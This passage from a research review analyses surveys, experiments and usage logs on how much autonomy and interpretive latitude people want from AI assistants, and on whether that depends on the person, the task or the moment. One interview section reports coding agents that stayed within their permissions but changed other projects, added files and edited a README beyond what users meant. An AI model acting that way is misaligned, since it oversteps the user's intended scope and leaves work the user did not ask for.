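| a pair setting, if a tenth of the remainder is pair effect | 37% | 46% |

One setting per user could thus capture at most 28% of the variance among the developers and 20% among the drivers. Adding shared task defaults makes almost no difference for the developers but doubles the figure for the drivers. Even for the drivers, the gains look modest when measured in levels. The 14 published averages have a variance of about 0.3, which is a fifth of the total, so the total must be about 1.5. One value for everybody would then typically miss a driver's wish by 1.2 levels out of a possible 4, a per-user setting by 1.1, and a per-user setting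 with task defaults by 0.95.

The shares also indicate how well an assistant can use a person's preference on one task to predict their preference on another. Once task averages are removed, a person's ratings of two different tasks should correlate at U / (U + P + O), which is 0.28 for the developers and 0.25 for the drivers. Both are within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Mischel reported for behavior in different situations.

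Suppose a driver wants weather updates at level 4, which is 1.23 above the average for that function. The average for sending text messages is 1.15, so the best guess for this driver is 1.15 + 0.25 × 1.23 = 1.46, and the assistant should still do little more than suggest a message. If it used level 4 for messages too, it would send them without asking, which the driver probably doesn't want.

More answers make the guess better. With the drivers' shares, an assistant should give the average of k answers about different functions a weight of k / (k + 3). Three answers get a weight of one half, and nine get three quarters. The developers' shares give slightly higher weights. One question about autonomy on a sign-up form (or about latitude, if it behaves the same way) would therefore provide rather little information, unless people can accurately average over their own tasks when they answer.

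Whether pair settings are worth storing depends on how much of the remainder is pair effect, which can't be determined from these surveys because nobody rated the same task twice. If half of the developers' remainder were pair effect, O / P would be 1, and a developer's own record on an activity would predict better than pooling once it held more than one observation. If only a tenth were pair effect, it would need more than nine observations. In Hönekopp's ratings of faces, about 60% of the comparable remainder was lasting private taste, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of coding agents.

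Both thresholds are probably too low for an assistant in use. The developers described a typical month, which averages out the afternoons when they were rushed. A single correction is fully affected by how rushed the user is that afternoon, so O would be larger and the assistant would need more corrections.

The unknown split also affects how disappointing the 28% figure is. Stored settings cannot capture occasion effects, so they should be judged against only the lasting part of the variance. If half the remainder is occasion effect, the lasting part is 65% of the total, and a per-user setting with task defaults captures 46% of it. If nine tenths of the remainder is occasion effect, the same combination captures 81% of the lasting part, and a designer would gain little from adding settings for each user-task pair, however much data the assistant collected. Wu and colleagues' data fit both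 cases equally well.

### Nine areas of life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine domains, and gave each participant one random scenario from each domain. The main question was how much of the task, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

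| Domain | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

People were more cautious about mental health, where 32% wanted no automation, compared with 10% for travel. But 10% wanted an AI to take over the mental health task entirely. A default based on the average preference would be wrong for people at both extremes.

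Wheeler and colleagues do not say how much of the variance the domains account for, but it can be estimated from their figures. The nine domain averages have a variance of about 0.07 and the 2,601 answers have a variance of about 1.67, so the domains account for roughly 4%. Individual tasks account for at least that much, because each domain mixes five different scenarios. Physical health, for example, includes both planning workouts and suggesting diagnoses from symptoms, and any difference between those two is part of the other 96%. On average, fewer than 60 people saw each scenario, which the researchers considered too few for comparing single tasks.

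The design could also have shown how strongly one person's answers correlate across domains, which is what a designer of a per-user setting would most like to know. The researchers' main statistical model allows for a correlation between any two answers from the same person, but they do not report its size. So there is no figure for everyday life to compare with the 0.28 and 0.25.

Some indirect evidence comes from a model with many predictors at once. People wanted more automation of a task if they trusted an AI agent with it, and each extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more automation. Having used AI for the same task before was associated with 0.16 points more. General attitude towards AI, self-rated knowledge of AI and frequency of use did not reliably predict the answers. A sign-up questionnaire would ask about these things, but they seem to add little once the person's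 view of AI on the particular task is known. The model may understate their influence, though, because it holds trust fixed. If a good general opinion of AI raises someone's trust on every task, that effect is counted under trust.

The same participants also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 26% asked for both independent execution and help or collaboration. One person wanted the AI to adjust health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". In 34% of the answers, people specified the form of the result or how the AI should interact with them. Those answers come closest to addressing latitude, and the scale from 0 to 4 does not capture them.

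### Why one survey points to the person and another to the task

Wu and colleagues call autonomy "developer-dependent", and Wheeler and colleagues call automation preferences "task-dependent". The findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared the developer share with the activity share, while Wheeler and colleagues compared domain averages and did not estimate a user share. With 289 answers behind each average, the 0.9-point gap between travel and mental health is far larger than chance would produce, but it is still a small part of the differences between individual answers.

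The choice of tasks also affects the result, as it did with Hönekopp's faces. Mental health and travel are further apart than any two of the 11 software activities, and the domains' share is correspondingly higher, though the difference is small (4% against 2%).

The drivers' survey shows more clearly how much the choice of functions can matter. Weather updates, ambient lighting and starting a movie have the most extreme averages. Without them, the variance between function averages would have dropped from about 0.30 to 0.07. Assuming that participants disagreed about the other functions as much as before, the task share would have fallen from 20% to about 6%, and the user share would have risen to about 24%. The 126 drivers' preferences would then have seemed to depend on the person nearly as much as the developers' did.

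Even when a survey covers a broad range of tasks, the task may account for little of the variance in answers. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked how much an AI should be involved in 100 tasks, from reading bedtime stories to jury duty, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (full automation). People agreed very little about individual tasks, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.063, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cleaning your house and breaking up with your partner were among the most contentious tasks. For ratings on a numerical scale, alpha is close to the share of variance due to the task, so the task would account for something like 6% of the variance here.

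Agreement was higher, at 0.174, when Lubars and Tan asked other participants to imagine someone else, such as a doctor, doing the task for them. People differ in how well they clean, for example, and whether they enjoy it, but those differences matter less when someone else does the work. Most requests to an assistant concern the user's own work, so they resemble the version of the survey with lower agreement.

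Lubars and Tan note that they could not tell whether some people consistently leaned towards AI, because each participant in their study rated only one task. They recommended that later researchers account for such leanings. Two 2026 surveys, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Zepf and colleagues, do so by having each person rate the whole list of tasks.

Larger surveys of work help less with this question than their size suggests. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) covered 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary. A survey organised by occupation is good for comparing tasks but poorly suited to showing how one person's preferences change between very different ones,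 because an accountant can't say much about a nurse's tasks.

For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues emailed a survey to 8,000 Microsoft developers, and 448 took part. Each chose the two or three categories of software work, out of five, that best matched their job, so people in different roles rated different tasks. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, developers accepted less AI autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome and more for demanding tasks. Those with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more in general. Both the person and the task matter in these results, but Wu and colleagues don't say in their summary which matters more.

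Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers what they would accept, whereas Wu and colleagues asked what they already granted. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why the activity mattered so little in their own data. People may believe that high stakes call for close supervision but leave the agent's settings unchanged in daily work. If so, the 2.1% share reflects developers' habits and understates how much their preferences depend on the activity.

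None of these surveys compares production code with brainstorming, the contrast that matters most for latitude. Wheeler and colleagues include a coding scenario, but they classify it as learning, along with practising a language.

### What the developer share contains

The 27.6% developer share includes everything that makes one developer's ratings higher than another's across all 11 activities, and some of that may have little to do with preference. Part of it may be response style, the habit of favouring one part of any scale. If response style made up half the developer share, the real user effect would be about 14% of the variance in the ratings, and the correlation between a person's true wishes on two activities would be about 0.16.

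Wu and colleagues flagged people who had given the same rating to every item in several question grids, along with other suspicious cases, and removed seven responses after reading them. This catches careless participants, but not someone who attends to every question and tends to give high ratings.

Another survey question, which asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without looking closely, provides a better test. Someone who picks high numbers out of habit should do so on both questions, whatever the activity. Developers who gave agents more autonomy in planning, architecture or security reported more approval without close review for all seven types of action. But Wu and colleagues found no significant association between autonomy in documentation or research and approval of any type of action. A general habit would have produced associations there too, so response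 style is unlikely to explain the whole developer share. It could still explain part of it, since the associations that did appear were modest (correlations of .16 to .43) and a weak habit might not produce significant ones.

Rankings avoid this problem because people who favor the high end of a rating scale can't rank every option first. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) had 21 people rank four household robots, from fully autonomous to fully remote-controlled by the user, for each of several tasks. Participants gave much more weight to their own control when the stakes were high, as when the robot had to prepare a snack for a child with allergies. The sample was small and mostly young women from one American university, so the study can't show how much of the variance is due to the user, the task, or the two together. But the same method would work for latitude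 in interpretation. For instance, researchers could show people a literal, a moderate and a free response to the same request and ask which they would rather have received.

The tools may also raise the developer share. Wu and colleagues note that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, not for each kind of work. A developer with such a tool can hardly report one level for tests and another for planning, so the single setting appears in the data as a stable personal preference. To that extent, the evidence that one setting per user suits developers comes from people whose tools offered only one.

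Some of the developer share may come from the developers' projects. About 38% of the participants worked on production systems, and 32% on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Someone who writes software for a hospital may supervise an agent closely in all 11 activities because of the project rather than a cautious temperament. Wu and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they did not ask anyone about two different projects. If the caution belongs to the project, a per-user setting will be wrong when the same developer works on a hobby project.

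### Who answered, and what they were asked

The drivers and the American adults judged situations they had to imagine. Zepf and colleagues deliberately gave no context, so one participant may have pictured starting a movie while driving and another while parked. The 60% includes such differences as if they were differences in taste. Wheeler and colleagues presented the domains to everyone in the same order, with household tasks first and personal finance last, so tiredness may have affected some averages more than others.

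Wu and colleagues' developers reported on their own practice, so their answers should be closer to what they do, although they still had to remember it correctly. Screening kept only 203 of 583 submissions. The largest group excluded was 251 people from the social media channel who had finished too quickly, though some of them may have been answering honestly.

None of the samples represents users of AI assistants in general, and this can change the variance shares as well as the averages. The user share depends on the mix of people, just as the task share depends on the mix of tasks. If a survey includes only enthusiasts, the differences between people shrink, and a per-user setting looks less useful than it would be for the public. In Wheeler and colleagues' sample, 88% described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. Wu and colleagues left out developers who had stopped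 using agents or never started. Many of those developers presumably would have chosen 1 for most activities, so including them would probably have raised the developer share above 28%.

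## Experiments that follow the same people from task to task

The surveys asked people about each task once, away from the work. Six recent experiments, with between 18 and 56 people each, put every participant through several tasks in a single session and recorded their choices each time. They measured delegation, checking or initiative rather than latitude in interpretation, but they show how much one person's choices vary from task to task.

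### Seven videos, one kind of task

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) seems at first to strongly support a per-user setting. In the study, 56 people from a technical university in Milan, most of them computer science students, watched seven videos of everyday activities. After each video, they answered a question about the order of events, read an answer that supposedly came from an AI, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They then said whether, to summarise a similar video, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result themselves, or leave the whole job to it. They chose to check in 59% of cases, to reject in 29% and to delegate fully in 12%.

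When someone trusted the system one point more than they usually did, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high (odds ratio 14.97, 95% confidence interval 7.14 to 31.37). Participants rated their trust just before choosing, so some of this association may come from passing doubts that lowered both the rating and the level of delegation. Trust also didn't fully determine the choice. When people rated their trust at 3 or 4, they still kept control in 79% of cases by rejecting the help or checking it.

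The same statistical model estimates how much people differ for reasons other than trust. It assumes that everyone has a hidden readiness to delegate, with one cut-off between rejecting and checking and another between checking and delegating. A person's readiness on a given video is the sum of the known influences (such as trust and the version of the interface), a constant for that person, and random noise. The constants have an estimated variance of 19.08. The noise follows a logistic distribution, which in this kind of model always has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Of the variance that the known influences leave unexplained, the share that lies between people is therefore

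19.08 / (19.08 + 3.29) = 0.85.

The 85% figure is about three times the user share in the survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, but it comes from seven nearly identical tasks. Every question was about the order of events in a short video, and the choice was always about summarising another video. If researchers asked the invented users Ana and Ben seven times about production code and never about brainstorming, they would find all the variance between people, because they would never see Ana's preference change.

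Under the variance model, a study with one kind of task can't separate the user effect from the pair effect, because each person's constant contains both. The constant also contains part of the occasion effect. The researchers told participants to expect a session of about 15 minutes, so someone who arrived tired or in a hurry probably stayed that way for all seven videos. The 85% shows that a person's earlier answers are a good guide to the next one within one kind of task on one day, which is better evidence for a pair setting than for a per-user setting.

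The figure is also uncertain. The paper gives no interval for the variance of 19.08, and other estimates from the same model are very uncertain. For instance, showing people an editable diagram of the video's events multiplied the odds of stronger delegation by 81, with a confidence interval from 21 to 313. If someone gives the same answer to all seven videos, the data can't show how extreme that person is, and the estimated variance can become very large. If the variance were a quarter as large, the share would be 59%.

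Even in a session this short, the odds that people chose stronger delegation rose by a factor of 1.22 with each further video, or about 3.3 from the first video to the last. Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether people were learning, getting comfortable or tiring. They treat the trend as exploratory, and its interval (1.02 to 1.45) nearly includes 1, which would mean no change.

### When the user has said how far to go

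In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) varied how far an agent went without asking, which they call intervention depth. An agent can prepare material quietly, suggest an action and wait, or carry it out. Thirty students and professionals who knew language models well read 14 scenarios. In four of them, they compared two agents that produced equally good work, one that respected the user's stated wish about approval and one that ignored it. In one scenario, the user has asked an agent to book language revision sessions but wants to confirm each one first. Participants chose the agent that matched the wish in 88.3% of comparisons.

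However, the scenario assigned the wish by asking participants to imagine being a user who had made that request. The researchers asked separately what participants would want for themselves. Participants picked the agent that matched the request in 85.7% of cases when the request agreed with their own preference and in 90.6% when it didn't. So the study shows that people expect an agent to respect an explicit instruction about approval, including one they wouldn't have given, but it doesn't show whether the wish belongs to the person or to the task.

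Oh and colleagues don't report whether the same participant wanted different depths in different scenarios, but their percentages suggest that some did. If all 30 people answered all four comparisons, there were 120 comparisons, and the three percentages are possible only if the request matched the participant's own preference in 56 and didn't in 64. Each person saw two scenarios in which the user required approval and two in which the user had waived it. Someone who wanted the same depth every time would agree with exactly two of the four requests, so 30 such people would produce 60 matches. There were 56, so at least two people changed their preference from one scenario to another. The true number could be far higher, because a person whose preferences vary can also match twice.

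The study offers better evidence about how much people mind each kind of error. In a second set of comparisons, one agent followed the user's wish about whether to ask first but left the work slightly incomplete, while the other ignored the wish and completed the work. When the user had required approval, 68.3% still preferred the agent that asked first. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, only 15.0% accepted worse work to avoid an unnecessary question. People minded an agent that acted without permission much more than one that asked needlessly. If the same holds for interpretation, the best setting lies on the literal side of a person's average, as in the earlier calculation with unequal penalties.

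A mismatch also affected later judgments. Participants read logs of a simulated week and rated their trust in the agent on days 2, 4 and 7. In one sequence the agent followed the user's wish, then went against it, then followed it again. Trust started at 4.43 out of 5 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the last action itself as appropriate (4.71). An assistant that applies one setting too broadly may therefore lose users' trust even on tasks where the setting was right.

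### A preference that comes from the agent's error rate

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied a case in which most people wanted the same thing. Their agents carried out jobs of 8 to 16 steps, and the researchers compared having users check only at the end with having them check at points in between. In a preliminary study of eight people, users looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Checking more often means more interruptions but fewer steps to search and redo. The researchers' algorithm works backwards from the last step and places the checks where the expected total time is shortest.

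In the main experiment, 48 people did three kinds of task under both arrangements, with a simulated agent whose speed and mistakes the researchers controlled. Overcooked is a cooking video game. The table's chance of an error-free run is the product of the steps' success rates.

| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Chance of an error-free run | Time saved by checking along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
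| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 17.4% |
| Editing images | 12 | 91% | 32% | 7.5% |
| Playing Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 31% | 15.6% |

Across the three tasks, checking along the way instead of once at the end cut completion time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred checking along the way, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. It makes sense that most people agreed, because when an agent completes a job without error only one time in three, a single check at the end is slow for anyone, whatever their temperament.

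A designer could use this agreement to set a shared default for the task, but the default would depend on the agent as much as on the task. If the agent improved, the same algorithm would schedule fewer checks, and presumably most people would want fewer. The experiment also made checking look more useful than it would be in practice, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, while the success rates in the table imply errors in about two runs out of three. Checking along the way saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the error came late. An assistant could not predict where the error would come from the user's name or the type of task.

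Participants stated their preference only once, after all the trials, so we can't tell from the 81% whether anyone wanted frequent checks for one task and a single check for another. Their comments suggest that some did. One would check often on "something elaborate like trip planning" and only at the end when adding groceries to a cart. Even a sincere preference like this can rest on a wrong guess about where the agent fails. The agent in the experiment often failed at shopping, and many participants who thought the task trivial expected few checks and were then frustrated by the mistakes.

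### The same person, different choices

Two other experiments recorded what people did at each step, so we can check how well one fixed value would have described each person.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club play a full game with an AI partner. On every turn, the player picked one of two roles. As the "brain", the player named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the AI chose the move. As the "hand", the player chose a move for the type of piece the AI named. Playing the brain resembles giving an assistant a loose instruction and letting it fill in the rest, so this experiment comes closer than most to testing how much latitude people give an AI.

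The players made 1,167 moves, 609 as hand and 558 as brain, and switched roles on 405 of them. Suppose the assistant had stored each player's usual role and always used it. A player who leaves her usual role and returns to it switches twice and makes at least one move in the other role, so the stored role would have been wrong on at least 17% of moves. It would have been wrong on at most 48%, the error rate from giving every player the hand role. The published totals don't narrow the range further.

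The position on the board accounted for some of the switching. The researchers trained a program on some players and tested it on others, so it could succeed only through patterns that players share. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61 from the board alone and 0.66 when it also had data on the player's gaze, the clock, and the game and earlier choices. These modest scores leave a lot of room for personal habits and passing states. The objective difficulty of a position did not reliably predict a switch. In interviews, players explained their choices by how hard a decision felt and how far they trusted the AI at that moment. One player switched to naming the pieces, instead of leaving that to the AI, after the AI lost a knight early on.

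When these players switched roles, the moves that followed were worse on average, by a chess program's measure, than when they did not switch. An assistant would be mistaken to treat every change of role as evidence of what serves the person best, though it is evidence of what the person wanted at that moment.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a coding agent's work. Each of 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with the agent. Its code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect that passed the tests participants could run. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. If vigilance were a fixed trait, each person should have caught both defects or neither. Of the 35 people with both outcomes recorded, 16 caught one and missed the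 other. The published totals imply that six caught both and 13 missed both.

| Silent defects caught | People | Expected if the two results were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| both | 6 | 5 |
| one of two | 16 | 18 |
| neither | 13 | 12 |

One person had an outcome for only one of the two tasks. The counts are close to what chance would produce if catching one defect were unrelated to catching the other. A study of 35 people could easily miss a weak personal tendency, and there was some sign of one, since beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. But the tasks differed even more, from 8% resolved for the hardest to 75% for the easiest. These figures measure how well people checked, and someone who checks badly may still want close control.

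The participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. When a person gave a higher rating than usual for them, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. But people who gave higher ratings overall had not reliably checked more than people who gave lower ones. A survey's user effect depends on such differences between people, so this is a reason to suspect that response style inflates the user share. However, the sample is too small to show that the differences between people's ratings were meaningless, and a rating of thoroughness isn't a rating of preferred autonomy.

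A third study, *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), gave each of 18 programmers three versions of a coding assistant. One responded only when asked. Another offered help when the programmer seemed to have reached a natural break. The last did the same, but also showed its presence with a moving cursor and let people hold conversations attached to particular lines of code. Unprompted help made the programmers more efficient but also interrupted their work. The visible cursor and local conversations reduced the disruption.

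People who find initiative intrusive in one tool may therefore welcome it in another that makes clear what it is doing, so a number stored for one tool may not transfer to the other. The programmers also reacted differently to the same tool. Many liked being free to concentrate on high-level design, while some worried that they no longer understood their code. These differences may reflect a user effect, but the experiment compared interfaces and wasn't designed to estimate one.

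### Hurry and mood

To estimate how much hurry and mood matter, an experiment could give the same people the same task with and without a tight deadline, or after something had cheered or annoyed them, and ask how much initiative they wanted the AI to take. None of these six studies did this. Chiatti and colleagues propose such a test of time pressure for a future study, varying how many questions participants must answer in the time available and letting them hand parts of the work to an AI.

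The closest comparison is in the study by Oh and colleagues. Participants imagined having a task to finish while an agent offered to do something else useful. When the agent's help would have competed with the current task, for instance by using up a limited AI allowance before a deadline, they accepted it in 26.7% of cases. When the agent did the work overnight, they accepted it in 97.8% of cases, even though the result needed correcting the next morning. In 63 of 90 answers, the same person refused the immediate help and accepted the overnight help. The scenarios combined a deadline with a shortage of resources, so they can't isolate the effect of hurry. Even when the immediate help needed only ten minutes of review and threatened no deadline, 64.4% preferred to have it done overnight.

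The chess players' interviews suggest that a single rule for time pressure would not work. One player said that when time was short they went back to the hand role and wanted the AI to narrow the options, because the brain role meant both choosing a piece and guessing what the AI would do with it. Another moved to the brain role and wanted the AI to finish the move, since even a poor decision would be a fast one.

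These are two people's recollections of one game, and no experimenter controlled the clock. But if the pattern is common, an assistant that noticed a user was rushed still wouldn't know which way to adjust. Suppose that half the participants in an experiment want one point more latitude under a deadline and half want one point less. The average doesn't move, so a researcher who compared only averages might conclude that hurry makes no difference, although it changes everyone's preference. To see whether each person reacts consistently, the researcher would have to test the same people in both conditions more than once. If each person does, part of the model's unpredictable occasion effect is really an if-then rule, which an assistant could store and apply whenever it had good evidence of a deadline.

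Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users. One said that when rushing they became "more mindless because I just need to get it done". Another thought they might not even notice this when very busy. A hurried person who accepts whatever the assistant produces hasn't necessarily chosen to give it more freedom. If the assistant recorded the acceptance as a preference, it would learn to interpret this user's requests more freely because they had no time to object.

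### What people choose in the act, and what a short session hides

It is hard to detect a preference that changes during a task with a survey. The chess players reconsidered their role on every move, but a question about their usual role would have produced only one answer. Before playing, 13 of the 21 said they would prefer to be the brain with a partner of similar strength, and 14 said they would prefer to be the hand with a stronger one. But the researchers didn't tell them how strong the AI was. Some tested it by taking the hand role when the best move was obvious, to see whether the AI would find it. An assistant that interpreted this choice as a lasting preference for the hand role would have been wrong.

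The experiments vary in how close they come to real choices. The chess players and the Python programmers acted on the task in front of them. The people in Chiatti and colleagues' study said what they would do with a future video, and their answer had no consequences. Oh and colleagues' participants imagined being somebody else. Zhou and colleagues' participants gave their opinion after experiencing both arrangements, so it was better informed than a survey answer about an unfamiliar tool.

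Even when people make real choices in a laboratory, they are working on tasks that someone else has set. If the invoice function in Ruth's case belongs to a researcher, a bad change causes her no trouble the next day, so she has less reason to insist on a literal reading. In short sessions, people are also still getting to know the assistant. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions had performed. The gain may come from practice as well as from the feedback. A setting learned from the first round would have underestimated how careful many participants were by the second.

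Recent events can matter over even shorter periods. When a task with a silent defect came straight after one that had failed visibly, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When a correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is unreliable, but it fits the idea that a failure makes people careful only for a while. In an hour-long experiment, a researcher could easily mistake this temporary caution for a trait.

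A longer study could separate these influences without being very large. Each participant would bring two kinds of their own work, such as production code and brainstorming, and make choices about both with and without a deadline. They would repeat this a week later, as Hönekopp's judges of faces did. That comes to eight sets of choices per person.

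## Interviews and usage records from everyday work

The people in those experiments spent about an hour on tasks set by someone else. In everyday work, people choose their own tasks, live with the results and use the same assistant for months. Researchers have studied everyday work through interviews and usage records. Interviews can reveal why someone watched an agent closely on Monday and ignored it on Friday, but they rely on memory and on what people will admit to. Usage records cover hundreds of thousands of sessions but don't show why people acted as they did.

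### What practitioners say about watching an agent

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether they recognised the same habits. Of those, 107 answered questions about permission requests, in which a coding agent asks to run a command, change a file or open a resource.

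Most respondents agreed on some requests. 98.1% were more willing to approve a request if access was read-only, and 82.2% were more willing if the environment was isolated, so a shared default would suit most people in those cases. They disagreed more about how to handle requests in general. While 20.6% said they approved requests by default, 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. Salerno and colleagues report each answer separately, so their figures don't show whether people who are strict about one kind of request are also strict about others.

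People watched the agent more or less closely depending on the circumstances. Most (70.1%) paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and several interviewees reviewed complex tasks more carefully. Once the agent had proved reliable, 31.8% paid less attention. Time pressure could end the checking almost entirely. One interviewee said, "I'm not going to read anything," about a delivery due in three hours.

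In addition, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The survey by Wu and colleagues could not detect this difference. If these respondents' answers are accurate, a single setting per user would be wrong for nearly a third of them on either work or personal projects.

The interviews also show that letting an agent act without asking is a different decision from letting it interpret a request freely. One participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README. Both agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had meant by their requests.

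### Three things "it depends" can mean

A person who says "it depends" may mean the kind of task, the stage the task has reached, or their own state that day. The answers about reading and deleting files concern the kind of task. The six-person study by Li and colleagues is better evidence about stage and state. One participant wanted suggestions only until she had set a direction, and another only when he was stuck. The kind of task can't explain either change, because both tasks in the study asked participants to design a hardware product.

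Some of the differences in that study look like stable differences between people. One participant liked to control his own workflow and worried that a very proactive AI "might influence my judgment". Another accepted suggestions as long as they were not constant. A third said, "I'm the kind of person who believes AI can handle everything." But each took part in a single session of about an hour, so we don't know whether these styles would have lasted a week or carried over to a different kind of work.

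The idea that people want different things at different stages is older than coding agents. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova described two ways programmers used GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as the user typed. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses the tool to write it faster. In one example, a programmer accepts a short command for splitting text because he was about to type it anyway. In exploration, the programmer uses the tool to work out what to do, such as which commands to use for drawing a chart.

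Programmers moved back and forth between acceleration and exploration within a single task. A suggestion that departs from the plan is a nuisance during acceleration but may be what the programmer needs during exploration, so even a separate setting for each kind of task would be wrong part of the time.

The tools now do much more of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and identify who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Perhaps the old alternation continues in this form, with people choosing what to do and leaving most of the rest to the agent. Each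 session has only one label, such as fixing or planning, so the analysis can't show whether the same person wanted different things at different points in a session.

| "It depends on ..." | Example | What an assistant would need |
|---|---|---|
| the kind of task | people let an agent read files but hesitate to let it delete them | a stored value for that kind of task |
| the stage | suggestions are welcome until the person has set a direction | evidence that the person has settled on one |
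| the person's state | someone skips the review just before a deadline | a sign of hurry, or a question |

A study that records only the kind of task will count stage and state as part of the occasion effect, along with measurement error. This is misleading for stage. If most people want fewer suggestions once they have decided what to do, one rule would work for them, and the assistant would only have to notice that they had decided. State is harder to detect, since the evidence is often outside the conversation.

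### Is a rushed approval a preference?

One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". An assistant that learns from approvals has to decide whether hurry changed how much freedom the person wanted the agent to have, or whether the person wanted the same as always but failed to enforce it.

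The interviewee with three hours left planned to skip reading the changes, test the result later and ship it if it worked, which is consistent with a changed preference. When time is short, reading every change takes up a larger share of it, so someone whose aims have not changed can sensibly choose to give the agent more room. That choice deserves the same respect as one made without time pressure, and an assistant that insisted on a careful review would be overruling the user.

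A lapse seems more likely for the person who approved without much thought, because there was hardly a decision to respect. People also lapse when they aren't hurried. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When they could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask, yet they explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

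Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic is defending its own product's new default, and it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Still, with an approval rate this high, an assistant can learn very little from an approval about the user or their reasons for giving it.

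One way to tell whether a hurried approval was a choice or a lapse would be to show people the next morning what they approved and ask whether they stand by it. The answer matters for what the assistant should do the next time they are rushed. It matters much less for an ordinary day, because either way a hurried approval is poor evidence of what the person wants when there is time. Salerno and colleagues' advice not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference therefore holds in both cases.

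### Habits in chat logs

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) examined 139,535 sessions that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Their version of the logs separates what a person asked for from the phrasing around it. In "please help me write a template email", the email is the task and "please help me" is the phrasing. They used a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers so they could measure how far apart any two pieces were.

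People kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped phrasing their requests in new ways. According to the fitted curves, an average regular user had made about 14 distinct kinds of request after 20 sessions, with only three or four kinds of phrasing. Users did not drift towards a common style either. The distance between two people's phrasing stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one person's successive sessions was 0.08 to 0.11.

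People who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, against 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues fitted a model to check that early use mattered beyond some people being polite. The check is weak, because a polite person writes "please" in the first week as well as the tenth. Whether early use or politeness explains the pattern, phrasing looks like a stable feature of the person.

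People's phrasing also varied somewhat with the task. The researchers had a language model sort the requests into six kinds, then measured how far each person's phrasing for one kind was from their phrasing for everything else. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen sessions. Phrasing for emotional support was nearly twice as far from the person's norm as the random sessions were. Coding, creative writing, editing and problem solving were well below that. Ideation and planning was only about 10% above random, so people asked for ideas in much the same way as they asked for anything else. Phrasing would therefore give an assistant little help in recognising when someone wants a free interpretation.

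These distances measure how far people's phrasing moved but not in which direction. The same distances could come from everybody becoming warmer when asking for emotional support, which is a task effect, or from one person becoming warmer and another terser, which is a pair effect. Phrasing is also a weak proxy for latitude, since someone who writes "please" may want the rest of the sentence read literally or freely.

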